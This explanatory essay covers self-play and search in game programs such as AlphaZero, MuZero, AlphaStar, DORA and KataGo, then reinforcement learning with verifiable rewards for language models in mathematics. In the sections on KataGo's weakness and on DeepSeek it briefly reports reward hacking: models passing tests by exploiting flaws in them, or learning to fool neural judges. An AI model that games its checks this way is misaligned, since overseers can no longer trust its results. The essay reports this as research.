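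The network's design also mattered a great deal. In a comparison of four designs trained on the same games, switching to a newer type of network improved the program by more than 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value in one network added about another 600. People made both of these design choices, which self-play could not have made.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). They used almost identical settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the one that learned chess could not play Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight training examples from it. AlphaZero made the method more general by dropping this step, which does not work for chess because pawns move only forward. The table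 shows the results.

| Game | Training time | Passed an earlier program | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | 91.2 percent of games won against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | 61 percent of games won against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

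The four hours in chess sound less astonishing given the hardware. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated the games and another 16 of a newer type trained the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the paper, reports 44 million chess games. AlphaZero had therefore played nearly 20 million games by the time it passed Stockfish.

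AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish depended on the match conditions. In the early version of the paper, both programs had exactly one minute per move, and AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo. In the thousand-game match of 2018, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, as in a tournament, and could divide that time among its moves. AlphaZero led by about 52 Elo in that match, although draws make such leads look smaller, as they do in Stockfish's own tests.

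AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. However, the two programs ran on different types of hardware, so it is hard to say what a fair match would have been. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat also still used a handwritten evaluation function.

### The network with and without search

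The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the same network with search.

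The policy's training signal comes from this gap. If the search always chose the network's first choice, copying it would teach the network nothing. The search chooses better moves than the network does, even though it relies on the network's own estimates, because it combines many of them and checks them against what the rules allow. This explains, at least for board games, how a system can learn something new from its own output.

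During training, the gap between the network alone and the network with search was probably smaller than 2,130 points, because the program searched for only about 0.4 seconds per move. Even so, the network alone never caught up, partly because every improvement in the network also improved the search.

Chess programs of this kind also play better with search than without it. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers reproduced its method in Leela Chess Zero, using donated computers to play the training games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports tournament ratings for both programs, with and without search. AlphaZero was rated 1,777 when it chose moves by its policy alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela was rated 2,292 by policy alone and 2,858 with search. Looking just one move ahead, and choosing the move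 that led to the position with the best value, raised the policy-only ratings to 1,992 for AlphaZero and 2,418 for Leela. The ratings are comparable only within this tournament, so these gaps cannot be compared with AlphaGo Zero's gap in Go.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much a network can learn from the results of a search. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the possible moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion evaluations, and trained a network to predict them. Without any search of its own, the network reached a rating of 2,299 in the tournament, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Learning from a search can therefore make a network strong, but this one remained about 400 points below Stockfish. The experiment also went through this process only once. In AlphaZero's training, what the network learns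 improves the next search, which then gives the network better results to learn from.

### What board games supply

Silver and his colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero knew nothing about Go beyond the basic rules, and they list the exceptions, such as the fact that the network's input had the shape of the board. This is a fair description of what they told the program about good play. But board games gave it much more than a beginner gets from a rulebook. In *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), the inventor of TD-Gammon had already pointed out that such games have clear measures of performance and are easy to simulate. The method received five things for free:

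1. Exact rules. A short program can determine which moves are legal and what position each of them leads to, without any unclear cases.
2. A perfect simulator. The search can try out a move, look at the consequences and take it back, hundreds of times before each real move.
3. A certain result for every game. The value always has a correct target, and nobody has to judge how well the program played.
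4. An opponent of equal strength. The program always has a copy of itself to play against.
5. Millions of cheap trials. On DeepMind's hardware, AlphaZero finished about 1,360 chess games per second, and a lost game cost nothing except computing time.

Each part of AlphaZero's training cycle depended on a different condition. The search needed the rules and a simulator, and without the search the policy would have had no better moves to learn from. If the results of games had been uncertain, the network could have learned to predict its own mistakes. Against a much stronger or weaker opponent, nearly every game would have had the same result. With only a few thousand games, AlphaZero would hardly have improved on random play.

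The third condition took some work even in Go. Under the scoring rules people use, the result can be unclear if players stop before settling the borders of their territories. DeepMind therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which give a definite score for any position, and ended every game after at most 722 moves. In chess, AlphaZero's training counted games above a certain length as draws. Such decisions are easy in games because nothing important depends on them.

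The fourth condition has a drawback, because a program that plays only copies of itself can keep weaknesses that none of the copies exploit, as happened with superhuman Go programs. DeepMind showed with its next program that the first two conditions are less essential than they seem, at least during the search.

### What MuZero did without

MuZero searches ahead using a model it learns from experience, rather than a simulator that follows the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which *Nature* published in 2020.

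MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position. MuZero runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but through hidden states. It is trained only to predict policies, values and rewards accurately from these states, up to five moves ahead, so they do not have to show where the pieces are.

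MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its learned model still performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds.

The same method learned 57 Atari video games from the screen, with points as rewards, and beat the previous best method in 42 of them. Most of this learning did not involve an opponent, so MuZero also managed without the fourth condition. However, search helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, and its benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the learned model was less accurate.

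MuZero's developers also tested how much search helps it learn. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced its training with a standard method that learns directly from rewards, without search. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In another test, MuZero learned to play well with only six simulations per move, and much better with more. Both results suggest that search provides a strong training signal outside board games too, but they come from a single game, and the first experiment changed the training target as well as removing search.

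MuZero still depended on most of what board games provide. It learned its model from real games, in which the rules determined what happened after each move and who won. In the Atari games, the console's software determined what happened after each action and counted the points. MuZero could be wrong about the consequences of a move while it was planning, but it always had results from the real game to correct its model.

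It also needed a great many trials. Even a version that made better use of its experience, by searching old games again with the latest network, played through 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of uninterrupted play at the console's 60 frames per second. Its model predicted a single outcome for each move, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work. They also did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

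## Games in which self-play fell short

AlphaZero succeeded in two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player with the right strategy provably cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. But that strategy can be hard to find through self-play. In the video game StarCraft II, self-play needed a great deal of human help, and in Go, researchers found ways to beat superhuman programs most of the time. The guarantee does not hold in the board game Diplomacy, which has seven players.

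### What an equilibrium guarantees

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, playing each move with a probability of one third.

Take a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have equal chances, such as chess when the players swap colours after every game. Let u(a, b) be the average result of strategy a against strategy b, and let σ be an equilibrium strategy. Against a copy of itself, σ averages 0. No other strategy π can do better against σ than that, so u(π, σ) is at most 0. Since one side's gain is the other's loss,

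u(σ, π) = −u(π, σ) ≥ 0

This holds even if the opponent knows σ. A program that found σ by playing against itself would never need to practise against anyone else. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that an idealised version of their self-play method reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though real programs only approximate it.

With a third player, the last step of the proof fails, because what one opponent loses may go to the other. Games that reward cooperation also often have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another. Someone who has learned to drive perfectly on the left will do badly in a country where people drive on the right.

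### Training in circles

Even in a two-player game, a program that trains only against its latest version may never find an equilibrium. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Training against it produces a version that always plays paper, the next version always plays scissors, and the one after that always plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is no better than the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play brings overall progress only if a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

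*Fictitious self-play* avoids the problem by training each new version against all earlier versions equally. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is still the best reply to one rock and one paper, so the third version plays it too. Against one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the program switches moves whenever two are equally good, the next three versions play scissors, the three after that rock, then three paper, and the cycle repeats. Of the first 99 versions, 34 play rock, 32 paper and 33 scissors.

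A player who picks one of these versions at random for each game is very close to the equilibrium. In every 99 games against this player, even the best opposing strategy wins, on average, only one more than it loses. Each version on its own is easy to beat, so the program has to keep the whole mixture.

### StarCraft II: human games and a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, in a game that takes thousands of steps.

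This makes it very hard to discover good strategies by chance. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but to find out, the program would have to build the right facilities, produce the aircraft and fly them well. A clumsy attempt loses the game, so reinforcement learning makes further attempts less likely.

AlphaStar began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players. Imitation alone made it better than 84 percent of ranked players. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept its policy close to the one it had learned by imitation. In some games it also received a reward for building the same things, in the same order, as a player in a randomly chosen human game.

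The table shows how much each use of human games contributed, in a simplified set-up with one map and shorter training.

| Version of AlphaStar | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

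On this scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418, so AlphaStar trained without human games was weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Longer training might have helped, and developers can also guide a program without using human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, beat a professional team after training with rewards that its developers had designed by hand. But both this program and the version of AlphaStar that learned from human games had much more guidance from people than AlphaZero did.

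Vinyals and his colleagues also tested ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the best method's 1,540, but the program was forgetting how to beat strategies it had beaten before. Against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, it won only 46 percent of games on average, compared with 71 percent for the best method.

Fictitious self-play raised the 46 percent to 69, but the rating fell to 1,143. Vinyals and colleagues explain that playing all past versions equally wastes many games on opponents the program already beats almost every time. AlphaStar instead chose a past version with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is its win rate against that version and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. It would therefore never play a version it always beat. The best method mixed games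 chosen this way with ordinary self-play.

The full training added opponents designed to find weaknesses. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main programs, even with strategies that would fail against other opponents. *League exploiters* looked for strategies that no program in the collection, or league, could handle. In the simplified set-up, adding main exploiters raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

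After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. It won 61 of its last 90 rated games against people, which is impressive but far from the dominance of chess engines. Because it played under anonymous accounts, these games did not test whether people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

### Diplomacy: strong play that does not fit other players

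In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They all write orders for their units, then carry them out at the same time. A player can support another player's attack, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn. The *no-press* version has no negotiation, so players have to guess what the others intend.

Bakhtin and his colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, and random ones are almost always useless. DORA therefore explored by taking promising sets and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 percent in 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. So a large number of possible moves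 does not by itself make it necessary to train on human games.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs play equally well, the single copy should get a seventh of the points, or 14.3 percent. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games. The researchers also trained a program, called the "human-based program" in the table, that started from human games and then improved through self-play.

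| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Human-based program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based program | DORA | 3.2% |

In Diplomacy, a single copy of the program DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while a single SearchBot among DORAs scored almost nothing. A simple ranking of strength can't explain these results, because two versions of DORA, trained by the same method from different random starting points, each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run settled into its own equilibrium, much as each country settles on a side of the road to drive on. Although the rules of Diplomacy determine who wins, they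 don't determine which habits of cooperation a player should expect from the others.

The human-based program did best when training stopped early and when self-play could not change the network that proposed its candidate moves, which imitated people. More self-play can therefore make a program worse at playing with outsiders. These tests used programs that had learned from people in place of human players, so they are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do among humans.

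Later work made closeness to human play part of the method. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a program whose training starts from networks that imitate human players. "Human-regularized" means that the program looks for moves with good expected results but is penalized for moves that people would be unlikely to make. Meta, formerly Facebook, also used human games for Cicero, its 2022 program for the full game with negotiation.

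Self-play can still succeed with more than two players, even without a guarantee. It produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have little need to coordinate. But many kinds of work are more like Diplomacy, because a good way to write a report or divide up a project depends on what colleagues expect.

### Go: superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Self-play fell short even in Go, a two-player game that requires no coordination. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does.

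Each of these *adversaries* started from a random network and learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more before each move.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

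This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the results go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues note that this goes against *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which argues that such circles become less common as players get stronger.

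The likely reason is that KataGo rarely builds such rings when it plays against itself, so it has few examples from which to learn to judge them. KataGo's developer also suspected its type of neural network, which may judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a different type of network, a *vision transformer*. A new adversary beat it in 78 percent of games, again by capturing a ring. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, though the researchers could not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

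### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings of stones. Soon the original adversary could beat only KataGo's weakest settings. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for much longer. They also tried nine rounds of training in which an adversary was trained to find new attacks and KataGo was trained to defend against them. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

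| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The two results for the last defence come from different adversaries. The one that won 81 percent of games took less than 5 percent as much computing to train as its opponent, but it won only 4 percent when that opponent used 4,096 simulations. Search also helped the December 2023 version, whose losses fell from 65 to 27 percent with 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The defences therefore made attacks harder and narrower but did not stop them. Most successful attacks still used a ring. People see the new rings as minor variations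 on the old ones and find them no harder to defend against, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single known attack took little computing, so training on enough different attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. They also suggest training with a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did.

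### Strong on average, unreliable in places

A program's Elo rating depends on the opponents it has played, so the rating is almost no help in finding a weakness that none of them exploits. *Exploitability* measures how much an opponent could gain by playing the best possible strategy against the program. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game as large as Go, and training an adversary gives only a lower bound. DORA was also very strong on average but highly exploitable. It beat top players in two-player Diplomacy but lost 90.5 percent of games to a program trained to exploit it.

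One can reply that these defeats took opponents built to beat the program, with a fixed copy of it to practise on. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The weaknesses make little difference to someone studying an opening. A program that continued to learn during an attack would also be harder to beat.

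Once the adversary had found the weakness, people could use it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people used the same idea to beat several other leading Go programs.

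How much such a weakness matters therefore depends on whether a person or a program is looking for it. In programming, training itself can lead a model to find one, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for passing the tests even when it does so by exploiting a flaw in them.

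## Mathematics: answers and proofs a machine can check

Mathematics is more like a board game than most other intellectual work is, because a program can often tell whether an attempt has succeeded. The simplest method is to compare the final answer with a known one. If the answer to a contest problem is 204, a few lines of code can check whether a model wrote 204. This takes very little computation, but it ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full marks. It also works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

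A *proof checker* is much stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Many mathematicians use one called Lean, which is also a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean does not need the answer in advance, so it can also check a proof of something nobody has proved before. However, it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, a valid proof may answer a much easier question.

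Lean gives a program exact rules and a perfect simulator, as chess gave AlphaZero. But a lost game is always a clear result, while a failed search for a proof may mean either that the statement is false or that it is true but too hard for the program. Proving theorems also involves no opponent that improves along with the program, so suitable problems have to come from somewhere else.

### Rewarding the better answers in a group

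The Chinese company DeepSeek used final answers to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic without worked solutions (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for keeping to a set format, is left out here.) The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

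A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the answer's *advantage*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

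Training adjusts the model to increase

J = average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

where ρ_i is the adjusted model's probability of writing answer i, divided by its probability before the adjustment. Making an answer more likely increases J if its advantage is positive and lowers J if it is negative. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, there is nothing to gain from making a good answer more than 20 percent likelier at once. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for this. AlphaStar's penalty kept it close to human play, but DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so its model could move a long way from where it began.

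AlphaGo Zero's search provided a separate training target for every move. Here a whole answer, which may be thousands of words long, gets a single advantage score, so training makes any useless detour in a correct answer more likely along with the rest. The method compensates by using many answers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

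DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted. Both results are well above the human competitors' average.

The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it how. Its score jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Longer answers seem to help the model in some of the ways that search helps a Go program, but without rules to check the intermediate steps.

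DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge these answers, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training. It did need them for DeepSeek-R1, a later model that also had to be good at conversation and writing. It used them for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of that model's training, and warned that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

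### AlphaProof's search for formal proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean to verify its proofs. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The program searches through possible proof steps in Lean. Training on each complete proof it finds improves the model, which helps it prove harder statements later.

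Such training needs many formal problems, but people had written few. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice. It worked through millions of statements over several weeks.

In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof continued to train during the contest. It generated variations of a problem and learned from the proofs it found for them until it could prove the original. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, stayed fixed during its matches.

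AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

The students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked on a Lean discussion forum whether that could count as a silver medal, since the students would also have solved far more in three days (Wieser and Buzzard, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, 2024). He still congratulated the team on beating earlier systems by a wide margin. AlphaProof sometimes needed days of further work on a single problem,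 unlike AlphaZero, which could play any number of strong games once trained.

DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers acknowledge that it has limitations with some other kinds of difficult problems.

### New ability or more reliable use of an old one

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so it must have learned good play during training. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a large amount of human mathematics before reinforcement learning starts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

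To find out, they gave base models and trained models many attempts at each problem and compared their *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

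Training can raise pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training raises the first chance to 60 percent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the base model. But the trained model can't exceed 50 percent with any number of attempts, and the base model overtakes it at 35.

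Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

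A model with hundreds of attempts may simply guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 problems in one set that the base model had solved, it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because an answer there has to pass a whole test suite.

They did find one method that extended what a model could solve, training it on a stronger model's worked answers. Stockfish similarly improved by learning from Leela's evaluations. But this method requires a stronger model, so it cannot explain how the best model improves.

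Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even when its pass@256 falls. Training usually samples only a few answers per question, eight in their experiment. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already practically 100 percent. Further training on that question can't raise it, but makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems it solved before. The last 15 of their 20 passes through the training questions raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to only 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

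They also looked at problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. The gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because the base model may already have been able to solve those problems on rare attempts. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of success per attempt still fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

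A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing whole benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on questions for which all eight answers were wrong, lowering the probability of those answers. On hard benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, while standard training lowered it to 46.7. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the refined method gained less than half a point or nothing. The experiments used one model with about 7 billion weights and one set of training questions.

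Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 percent, it solves the whole problem about 17 percent of the time. Training can therefore enable a model to solve a problem it almost never solved before, just by making it better at steps it could already do.

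With about 1,000 attempts, the untrained model would probably solve this problem too, so by the pass@k measure the ability is not new. But for longer problems, no realistic number of attempts could replace the training. If a problem has 20 steps, a model with a 30 percent chance of getting each step right has about a 1 in 29 billion chance of solving it, while a model with a 90 percent chance per step has a 12 percent chance.

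To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. After training, the models could solve problems they couldn't solve before. Their success rates on the combined problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the single steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The models also got worse at some individual skills, because the training rewarded only their average performance.

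Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a small model over 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. They planted errors in its calculations and tested how well a simple program could detect them from the model's internal activity. The program's accuracy hardly changed during training, so the model apparently did not develop a better internal representation of mistakes. However, its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent instead of falling, a difference of about three problems out of 128.

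*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to finding something new. It describes 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This suggests that training can create new internal mechanisms, but not that they solve problems the base model could not.

The evidence so far fits the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute. Training mostly makes the base model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points to theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers.

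A language model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, so someone has to find it easier problems first. AlphaProof's variations are one way to do this. Self-play in Go avoids the difficulty because a random player wins about half of its games against another random player, so AlphaGo Zero had wins to learn from at the start.

These experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so they don't settle what happens in the largest training runs. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

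### From contest problems to open questions

Mathematical contests are now too easy to show differences between the best systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI declared Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, saturated, meaning that the best models have little room left to improve on it.

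Open problems are a harder test because nobody has an answer to compare with. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected that the model had only found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A proof checker like Lean could not have caught it, because it can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is new.

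A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

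Lean has checked only some of these results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main ones have a formal proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, that about half had appeared without full verification.

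OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Checking them will take a long time, partly because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems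 and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, called the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

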